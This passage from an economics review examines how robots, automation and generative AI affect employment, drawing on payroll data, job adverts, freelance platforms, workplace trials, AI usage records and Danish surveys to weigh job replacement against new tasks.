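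The loss came mainly from working fewer days, as workers spent time without a job. In *Automatic Reaction* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Bessen and colleagues report little change in wage rates. Unemployment and other benefits made up for only part of the loss. Older workers and those who had been with the firm for a long time lost the most. In the 2025 version, losses were also larger at small firms and among people with a middle level of education.

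Mass layoffs are a useful comparison because economists have studied them for decades. Automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs did, and more gradually. This may partly explain why replacement is hard to see in national employment figures even where it harms the people involved.

When Dutch firms invested in computers instead, their workers had no such losses. These workers could have kept their earnings because computers created new tasks for them, because computers took over few of their old tasks, or because the firm had enough other work to offer. The comparison therefore cannot show that automation causes replacement and computers cause reinstatement.

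The Dutch data also help explain why so many studies find that automating firms grow. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen and colleagues found that employment and revenue grew faster at firms that automated than at firms that did not, but that employment growth at the automating firms slowed markedly around the time they automated. This timing suggests that automation slowed hiring at firms that were growing for other reasons, although a simple comparison of the two kinds of firm would suggest that automation leads to hiring.

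Of all the evidence, these records come closest to showing replacement as workers experience it. But they measure who left, not which tasks machines took over. A clerk may leave because software now does the filing, or because the firm reorganised and moved the office at the same time. The estimates also leave out people the firm would have hired if it had not automated, like the young Germans in the regional study who never started a factory job.

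### New processes and new products

A firm can use a new machine to make the same product with less labour, which economists call process innovation, or to make something it could not make before, which they call product innovation. European governments regularly ask firms about both, so researchers can compare their effects on employment.

Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues (2014), in *Does Innovation Stimulate Employment?*, used such surveys from France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for the years 1998 to 2000. In simplified form, their model is

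$$l=\alpha_0+\alpha_1 d+y_1+\beta y_2$$

where $l$ is the growth of the firm's employment, $y_1$ is the growth in output of its old products, and $y_2$ is the output of new products as a percentage of the firm's initial output. The indicator $d$ equals 1 if the firm introduced a new process but no new product. $\alpha_0$ is usually negative, because firms gradually learn to make old products with less labour, and $\alpha_1$ is negative if a new process saves more. $\beta$ compares the labour needed for new products with the labour needed for old ones.

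Suppose a firm becomes 6 per cent more efficient at making its old products. It also launches a new product with sales equal to 20 per cent of its initial output. Half of the buyers would otherwise have bought an old product, so output of the old products falls by 10 per cent. If $\beta$ is 1, employment grows by $-6-10+20=4$ per cent. The launch itself adds 10 percentage points to employment growth, half of what it would add if the new product took no sales from the old ones.

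Harrison and colleagues found $\beta$ to be close to 1, meaning that new products took about as much labour to make as old ones. New processes alone had fairly small effects on employment, while growing sales of new products more than made up for the labour that firms saved on old ones. The model accounts for customers who switch from a firm's old product to its new one, but it does not measure how many customers came from other firms. As with robots, the gain for an industry may therefore be much smaller than the gain for the innovating firms.

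The Finnish grants seem to have worked mainly through new products. Firms had to explain in their applications why they wanted the machinery. Hirvonen and colleagues found that 74 per cent mentioned expansion, 31 per cent new products and 14 per cent reasons to do with their workforce. One maker of engine pistons bought a robot and a computer-controlled machine tool because it could not make its newest pistons with its old equipment. Applicants had a reason to stress growth to a government office, so their statements are not conclusive. But in a separate survey reported in *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (2025), a presentation of the same research, 43 per cent of firms rated products tailored to a customer as a very important aim, and 21 per cent rated lower labour costs as very important.

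Price changes support the same interpretation. Grant winners' prices rose, as expected if they were selling better or more specialised goods, while French robot adopters' export prices fell, which would fit with making the same goods more cheaply.

Reinstatement, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, depends on new tasks. Product innovation also creates work for people while other technology is saving labour, but a new product may not require new tasks. The Finnish firms, for example, employed trained machinists and welders both before and after they got their grants. A firm can also create new tasks without a new product, as an insurer does when it hires its first database administrator but sells the same policies as before.

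The labour share helps to distinguish employment growth through existing kinds of work from growth through new tasks. If a new product takes as much labour as the old one for the same value of output, employment grows with sales and the labour share stays the same. New tasks would raise it. The labour share at the Finnish firms did not change measurably. This fits growth through existing kinds of work, but it also fits equal amounts of replacement and reinstatement.

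## Payrolls, job adverts and freelance platforms: early evidence on generative AI

Economists studying robots can draw on decades of records, but generative AI came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few datasets show which firms use it or for what. Most researchers therefore score each occupation by how much of its work the technology could affect, then use monthly or quarterly data to compare employment in high- and low-scoring occupations.

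### How exposure scores work

Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. In a widely used version, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 rate every task. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It counts as half if that would need extra software built around the model. An occupation's score is roughly

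$$\beta=\text{share of tasks exposed directly}+0.5\times\text{share exposed with extra software}$$

If four of an insurance clerk's ten tasks are directly exposed and another four are exposed only with extra software, the occupation scores $0.4+0.5\times0.4=0.6$. Researchers usually rank occupations by this score and divide them into fifths.

A high score means that AI could save a lot of time. It does not show whether AI would take over the task or help the clerk do it faster, and only taking over the task is replacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms. The score also covers only tasks already on O*NET's list, so it contains no information about reinstatement.

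The Anthropic Economic Index, which Handa and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures actual rather than potential use of AI. It counts how many conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, concern each O*NET task. Claude also classifies the conversations as "automative", where the AI substitutes for the person's work, or "augmentative", where the AI complements that work. In augmentative conversations, the AI still helps with existing tasks, whereas the augmentation patents described earlier resemble what an occupation produces and often precede new job titles.

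### Young workers in American payroll data

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) linked these scores to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Fortune (2026) also reports small differences, based on the public dashboard that accompanies the research. In the year to April 2026, employment fell by 0.2 per cent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 0.1 per cent in the least exposed.

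Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 per cent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower in 2026 than if it had grown as fast as in the others ($0.89/1.10\approx0.81$).

The gap was 15 per cent by the same measure in July 2025, so it has since widened. The 16 per cent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in November 2025 is not comparable, because it came from a model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. They have since switched to the simpler measure, which needs no modelling choices and changed less when they improved their data.

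Older workers in the same occupations are a second comparison group. The table shows the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. These estimates come from a smaller set of firms whose records go back to 2018.

| Age | Most exposed occupations relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9% |
| 26–30 | −4.8% |
| 31–34 | −1.4% |
| 35–40 | +0.1% |
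| 41–49 | +3.1% |
| 50 and over | −0.9% |

Only the estimate for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero. If customers had stopped wanting what these occupations produce, one might expect older workers to lose jobs too.

But a firm can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, and that hurts young people most, whatever the reason for shrinking. The gap seems to have arisen this way, since firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, while those already there did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. A general hiring slowdown could do extra damage in exposed occupations because more of them require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21.

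Brynjolfsson and colleagues find their most direct evidence of replacement in the usage data. When they put all the usage measures in one regression, an occupation with one standard deviation more automative use had about 10 per cent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. Augmentative use had no measurable relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with 2.4 per cent higher growth among those aged 41 to 49. The researchers suggest that AI can substitute for what people learn from books and courses, but complements what they learn through experience.

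Base pay grew at about the same rate in exposed occupations as in others, so the combined pay of young workers in exposed occupations probably fell behind by about as much as their employment did. However, the pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The 19 per cent figure would overstate the loss if young people who could not find exposed jobs took less exposed ones, because that would have raised employment in the comparison group. The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for 57 per cent of young workers' jobs in 2022, and young workers' total employment fell by about 2 per cent. If AI had only moved young people from more exposed to less exposed occupations, employment in both groups would have fallen by about 2 per cent without AI, and the loss in exposed occupations due to AI would be about 9 per cent. That extreme case is unlikely,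 since young workers' employment in less exposed occupations grew at about the same rate as older workers'.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and other explanations

Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American share prices rise by more than 70 per cent and job openings fall by more than 30 per cent after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The dates alone cannot identify the cause of the fall in openings, which many people blamed on AI. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back at about the same time as ChatGPT's release, after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

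Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adding controls to the regression for workers aged 22 to 25. The table again compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

| Control for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% | −19.3% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | −17.4% |
| Remote work | −15.2% | −18.5% |
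| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% | −5.9% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| All three | −8.0% (not distinguishable from zero) | −5.1% (not distinguishable from zero) |

**Interest rates.** Higher interest rates hit trades like construction hard, and construction has little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have harmed the comparison group more than the exposed occupations. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies and other office employers. The gap between the two groups also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which weakens the case for interest rates as the explanation.

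**The end of the pandemic hiring boom.** Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changed the estimate, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller. The decline is therefore not confined to the companies that hired most heavily during the boom.

**Trends that began before ChatGPT.** Early in the pandemic, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. This relative employment had lost all of that gain by November 2022, and it then fell to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The end of the boom alone should not have pushed it below that level, but a slow decline with some other cause could have, and Frank and colleagues (2026) found that conditions in exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that, because of such trends, their estimates do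 not show what AI caused.

Remote work could explain some of the link between AI exposure and junior employment. If people can do a job from home, someone abroad can often do it for less, and managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online profiles and job adverts and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data and still found a link. They also found it in exposed jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, so offshoring is unlikely to be the full explanation.

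Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate by at least half. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have left new graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Alternatively, AI may be good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. In jobs that employ few graduates, however, the gap appears among workers up to the age of 30, which poor schooling during the pandemic does not easily explain.

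The decline among young workers was steepest in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may also have more of the industries that were struggling for other reasons.

### Results from national data

ADP's payroll data overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with the American Community Survey, which represents the whole population. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 per cent relative to the least exposed in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 per cent in the survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from a fall of 5.5 per cent to a rise of 1.1 per cent.

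The two sources show similar falls in professional, information and financial services, of 23 per cent in the payrolls and 21 per cent in the survey. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey, or from young people moving to employers outside the ADP sample, such as new small businesses. The decline therefore looks real in office industries, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

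Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the monthly Current Population Survey and have since extended their data to the first half of 2026. They measured how much each occupation's exposure changed as AI improved. For each standard deviation of that change, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent over three years, or about 10 per cent among those without a degree. At least half of the effect remained after they controlled for remote work. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which again suggests that fewer people were entering them.

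Total employment in exposed occupations fell by about 1.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. Under-30s hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8 per cent loss among them alone would lower the total by about 2 per cent. The near-zero national figures are therefore compatible with large losses among beginners.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the same survey, estimates almost no change in how often young people without a job entered the most exposed occupations, relative to people aged 30 to 49. But the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, on an entry rate of only about 2.7 per cent, so a fall of more than a quarter could go undetected.

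*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, avoids the problem of small occupations by tracking graduates by subject. It finds that among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. This helps explain why payroll records show steady pay. Those pay figures are for people working in exposed occupations, so they leave out a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop.

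Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares graduating in computer science and related subjects to graduating into a major recession. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks that evidence broken down by degree subject strengthens the case for AI's role, but that the correction in technology hiring may also have contributed. The effects of AI and the hiring correction are hardest to separate in computer science.

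### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score is the same for every employer, whether or not it uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) instead identified firms that had adopted generative AI by their adverts for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build it into the firm's work. The May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025, with seniority taken from résumés.

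Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell sharply relative to firms that had not adopted it, while their senior employment barely changed. According to a summary by AI World, the slowdown in junior hiring began in the first quarter of 2023, and the effect was largest for workers with mid-tier educational backgrounds.

This design addresses one weakness of the payroll study, because a national shock to an occupation should affect adopters and non-adopters alike. But firms choose when to adopt, a problem familiar from research on robots. A company that already plans to employ fewer junior workers may be more likely to hire an integrator. Many firms also use AI without advertising for an integrator, so the comparison group includes some adopters, which would make the estimated effect too small.

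Hosseini and Lichtinger's framework gives two reasons why junior hiring could fall. AI can take over tasks that juniors did, or it can let fewer people do the same tasks. Both are replacement under Hötte and colleagues' definition, but only the first is replacement under Acemoglu and Restrepo's. The résumés show how many juniors a firm employs, but that number doesn't show whether either reason applies.

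Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, come closer to measuring tasks. They used text analysis of résumés and task descriptions to estimate how exposed each occupation's tasks were to AI at each firm from 2010 to 2023. Employers later needed less labour for the more exposed tasks. The effect on the occupation as a whole depended on the average exposure of its tasks and on how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them.

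Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with two examples. Automatic telephone switching took over nearly everything an operator did, whereas a tool that automates expense reports for academic economists frees time they can spend on research. Suppose two occupations each divide a 40-hour week equally among four tasks. In the first, AI takes over one task completely and frees ten hours for the other three. In the second, it takes over a quarter of every task. Average exposure is 25 per cent in both, but only workers in the first occupation can move their time to tasks that AI doesn't affect. Demand for them should therefore fall less, and could even rise.

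To separate the effect of AI from other reasons for a firm's growth, Hampole and colleagues used an instrument based on the universities each firm had traditionally recruited from. A firm with ties to a university that begins to produce AI specialists can adopt AI more easily, regardless of how its sales are changing. The instrument would fail if those universities also supplied other talent that helped the firm grow.

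Hampole and colleagues found that employment in occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others, but that AI also made firms more productive, which raised employment across all the firms' occupations. The overall effect on employment was modest. In the terms of the task model, the productivity effect nearly offset replacement, and new tasks were not needed to explain the result. As with robots, some of the extra jobs at firms that adopted AI may have come at the expense of jobs at their competitors.

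Nearly all of the period they studied predates ChatGPT, so the results mainly concern older forms of machine learning. Acemoglu, Autor and other economists studied online job adverts and also found no clear relationship between AI exposure and employment in whole occupations or industries in that earlier period. The offset may be smaller for generative AI if it can do a wider range of an occupation's tasks.

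### Freelance platforms

Clients on freelance platforms hire for single projects, sometimes lasting only a week or two, so they can respond to a new technology much faster than an employer with permanent staff. Their adverts also describe the skills they want, which lets researchers look for falling demand for some skills and rising demand for others in the same data.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, did both. They grouped skills according to whether ChatGPT could substitute for them, complement them or do neither, and used the unaffected skills as the comparison group. Teutloff and colleagues estimate these changes relative to what they would have expected without ChatGPT:

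| Type of work | Change in demand |
|---|---|
| Substitutable skills, such as writing and translation | −20 to −50% |
| Machine learning programming | +24% |
| Developing AI chatbots | Nearly tripled |

Demand for substitutable skills fell most for projects lasting one to three weeks. Demand for novices with complementary skills generally declined, much as junior employment did at ordinary firms.

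A separate study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023 found a similar fall. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that listings for easily automated work fell by 21 per cent relative to listings for work that depends on manual skills. Interest rates are a less convincing explanation here, because they would have to reduce clients' demand for translations but not for chatbots.

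Growth in chatbot development is some of the clearest evidence of reinstatement by generative AI. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* quotes the researchers describing chatbot development jobs as new, and building a chatbot on a large language model involves tasks that hardly existed before. Machine learning programming is weaker evidence because people were doing it long before ChatGPT.

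Percentages can exaggerate how far the gains make up for the losses. If a platform had 10,000 adverts for writing and 100 for chatbots, a 30 per cent fall in writing adverts would remove 3,000, while a tripling of chatbot adverts would add only 200. The writers would also need to learn to program to do the new work. A platform's adverts also do not show what clients do elsewhere. A client who stops buying translations may be using ChatGPT, and one who stops advertising for chatbot developers may have hired some permanently.

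### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job adverts and careers, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

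The 1.5 million shortfall, unlike the counted fall of 700,000, depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment was on that trend at the end of 2019, growth only about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than assumed would account for the whole shortfall. The report lists higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

Its figures on job adverts are more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI is widespread, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. However, the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when these industries may have hired unusually many beginners.

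Call centres are a useful case because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, but had not done so in any of the previous 62. Before ChatGPT, call-centre jobs in middle-income countries grew in line with other office and administrative work. Afterwards they stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing.

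Moving jobs abroad can't easily explain a worldwide fall, though it could explain why the decline began in rich countries. However, Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call-centre employment as still growing fast. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports continued growth in Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That industry also includes information technology and other office services, so it can grow even if its call centres don't. Where work is still moving to the Philippines, offshoring would look like replacement by AI to anyone using only American data.

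Revelio also tracked where people went after leaving call centres in middle-income countries. Of those who changed jobs, 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product) or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Better-paid office work was growing, but few of the people leaving call centres moved into it.

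### The search for new AI work

Job adverts now mention AI far more often. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand for "AI fluency" in the United States has grown elevenfold since 2022. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025.

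These figures count requirements in adverts, not new jobs. An insurer that starts requiring claims clerks to know how to use a chatbot has changed the advert, and perhaps some of the tasks, but may employ no more clerks than before. Hosseini and Lichtinger's integrators are better examples of new work. The firms that advertised for them are the same ones at which junior employment fell, so replacement and reinstatement may be happening there at the same time, for different people.

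Payroll data are poorly suited to finding new jobs created by generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort job titles using a 2010 occupational classification, which has no category for people who build generative AI into a company's systems. These workers probably count as programmers or other computer specialists. Any new AI work of this kind therefore raises employment in an exposed occupation and makes the measured decline smaller. The 19 per cent shortfall is a net figure, and nobody knows how much replacement and reinstatement it combines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture little of the new work AI may create. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* describes the same difficulty in using standard data to track jobs created by new technologies in general.

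The short period since ChatGPT's release matters even more. If new work linked to technology grows at its long-run pace of about 0.13 percentage points a year (a third of 0.4), it would add only about half a point in three and a half years. This work would be spread over hundreds of occupations, mostly under job titles not yet in the census index. Studies would therefore probably not find it by mid-2026, even if generative AI eventually creates as much new work as earlier technologies did.

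The decline in exposed occupations took about 6 percentage points off total employment among workers aged 22 to 25, and jobs in less exposed occupations replaced only about two-thirds of that. Total employment in this age group therefore fell slightly, while it grew in every older group. New AI work has not yet grown fast enough to fill the gap, because if it had, these workers' total employment would have risen however their jobs were classified.

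## Experiments, usage records and surveys: evidence from inside the job

Payroll records show how many people a firm employs, but not how they spend the day. To learn more about the work itself, economists compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't, AI companies classify the requests that people send to their models, and researchers survey workers and managers. Most of this evidence covers only the people who use the technology, and leaves out how customers and hiring managers respond.

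### Trials with support agents and programmers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a firm that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents with and without it over the same months. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little.

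*Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, notes that average customer satisfaction and resolution rates hardly changed in the earlier study. It describes that study's results as consistent with the assistant passing on the best agents' methods to the others. At Alibaba, there were signs that AI could disrupt how top performers worked.

A smaller trial with programmers had the opposite result. Becker and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

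The slowdown is a poor guide to programming today because the trial used tools from early 2025, which have since improved greatly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites other studies in which AI agents raised programmers' productivity by 35 to 40 per cent. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more here, because many surveys rely on workers' estimates of the time they save.

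Trials like these measure time, quality or output on tasks that people already do, because both groups must perform the same task to be compared. They tend to miss reinstatement, since a task that the tool creates, such as checking its answers for invented facts, has no counterpart in the group without it.

### How demand changes the result

If agents resolve 14 per cent more issues per hour, the same number of issues takes 12.3 per cent fewer hours ($1/1.14\approx0.877$). But the firm may not need fewer agents if it also has more issues to resolve.

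Suppose labour is the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers. If $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price, the hours needed change by a factor of

$$\frac{1.14^{\varepsilon}}{1.14}=1.14^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −12.3% |
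| 0.5 | +6.8% | −6.3% |
| 1 | +14% | none |
| 2 | +30% | +14% |

A trial would measure the same 14 per cent gain in all four cases. Demand for customer support may respond little to lower costs, as in the first row, because people usually contact a support line when something has gone wrong. Demand for a firm's software or legal advice could respond much more.

The gain in speed, like an exposure score, doesn't show whether software has taken over a task. The assistant might write replies for the agent to approve, which would be replacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, or it might only find the right page of the manual. Either could help agents resolve 14 per cent more issues. The extra hours in the last row would be a productivity effect.

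The larger gain for beginners does not show that firms will hire more of them, because the agents in the trial already had jobs. A firm whose beginners become proficient sooner might hire more of them in place of experienced staff, or it might need fewer recruits because each one handles more customers. The falling employment of young workers in American payroll data is therefore compatible with the trial's results.

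### More code, but few more releases

Factors other than demand can also limit output. From 2022 to 2026, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

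They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own. The number of "commits", or recorded sets of changes to the code, rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent once developers added interactive agents, and 180 per cent with all three. The effect on finished software was much smaller:

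| Stage of production | Effect of all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits | +180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the later stages, where people still have to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, so the two are poor substitutes.

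A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Suppose finished output $y$ depends equally on the amount of code $x$ and the amount of human review $h$, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

$$y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the amount of code doubles and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and no amount of code can raise it much further. A firm that wants more software than that needs more reviewers or tools that can review code.

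This gives one reason why replacement in coding could raise demand for other work in the same job. More code review would not be reinstatement in the narrow sense, because programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI. Designing a system to supervise a dozen coding agents would be a better example, but the GitHub data do not separate that work from code review.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for signs that people were using more software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly in Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms. Many of the added apps had almost no users, perhaps because they were poor or because people need time to discover them.

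The app stores leave out software that firms write for themselves or sell to other businesses, and demand for that software could be growing faster. The developers also chose to adopt AI, perhaps just before starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of different trends before adoption and, as a check, applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Even if the adopters were busier for other reasons, that would not easily explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

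### What usage records mean by automation and augmentation

Records from AI companies cover far more kinds of work than any trial. The Anthropic Economic Index, which the payroll study used to measure AI use, sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns (Anthropic, 2026, March report). Two count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task, and in a "feedback loop", the user sends the result back for changes. Anthropic's June report (2026) gives the examples of translating a document and making an email more casual. The other three patterns count as augmentation. In these, the user works on something with Claude ("task iteration"), has it check finished work ("validation"), or asks it to explain something ("learning").

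In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52 per cent of conversations on its Claude.ai website as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegate more. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of such uses as automation.

These labels describe how someone uses the model, whereas replacement and reinstatement describe what happens to the demand for labour. The two can differ in either direction:

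| Conversation | Likely label | Effect on demand for labour |
|---|---|---|
| A firm has Claude translate letters that it used to send to a translator | Automation | Replacement |
| A tourist has Claude translate a menu | Automation | Probably none |
| A shop owner drafts a contract with Claude over many rounds instead of paying a lawyer | Augmentation | Replacement of some of the lawyer's work |
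| An employee in a newly created job works with Claude to design tests for a chatbot | Augmentation | Reinstatement |

Cases like the tourist's and the shop owner's are probably common. Personal conversations made up 42 per cent of Claude.ai use in February 2026, and much of that use involved tasks nobody would have been paid to do. In the June survey of Claude users, 27 per cent reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Some of those users may have worked closely with the model, but the records do not include the people who lost the sales.

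Similar work could also be labelled augmentation in Anthropic's chat and office products but automation in Claude Code, its programming tool. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. When programmers move from the chat website to Claude Code, the website's automation share can fall even though the programmers are delegating more.

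Automated use can also grow while its share of conversations falls. If the number of conversations doubles and the automated share falls from 50 to 45 per cent, the number of automated conversations rises by 80 per cent.

The labels are still informative, because in the payroll study young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with more automative use. But when Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage, those with more automated conversations were more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. A worker who delegates a task may keep the benefit, at least for a while, and any loss may fall on someone else. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own.

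The survey is not representative of workers in general. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. It also left out people who rarely use Claude.

### Danish surveys linked to pay records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked workers' answers about their tasks to official records of their monthly earnings and hours until December 2024. They ran the survey with Statistics Denmark in late 2024, covering 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers.

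Employers encouraged about 43 per cent of the workers to use chatbots and banned only 6 per cent from using them. Use depended heavily on what the employer did. Where employers took no initiative, 41 per cent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 per cent used one every day. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had used one for work and 28 per cent used one every day.

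In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at a modest 3 per cent, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. But among chatbot users whose employers provided all three kinds of support, 19 per cent said they saved over an hour on each day they used a chatbot. Eighty-five per cent of users spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks.

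The survey also covered new tasks, which makes it one of the few sources of direct evidence on reinstatement. About 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers took no initiative, compared with about 17 per cent where they did. Checking AI output and ensuring its use followed the rules made up about a third of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting chatbots into existing work made up about a quarter. Much of the rest was producing text or ideas with AI.

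Some of these tasks fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of new tasks better than others. Teachers reported detecting homework written by AI, which they had no reason to do before chatbots existed. Ten per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of the technology, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. By contrast, a marketing employee who prompts a chatbot for product descriptions is doing an old task in a new way, although they may regard the prompting as new.

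The percentages are shares of people, not of hours worked. If an office clerk saves an hour a week on letters and spends it checking a chatbot's answers, one task shrinks and another appears, but the clerk's hours and pay stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard think this kind of reorganisation helps explain what they found in the official records.

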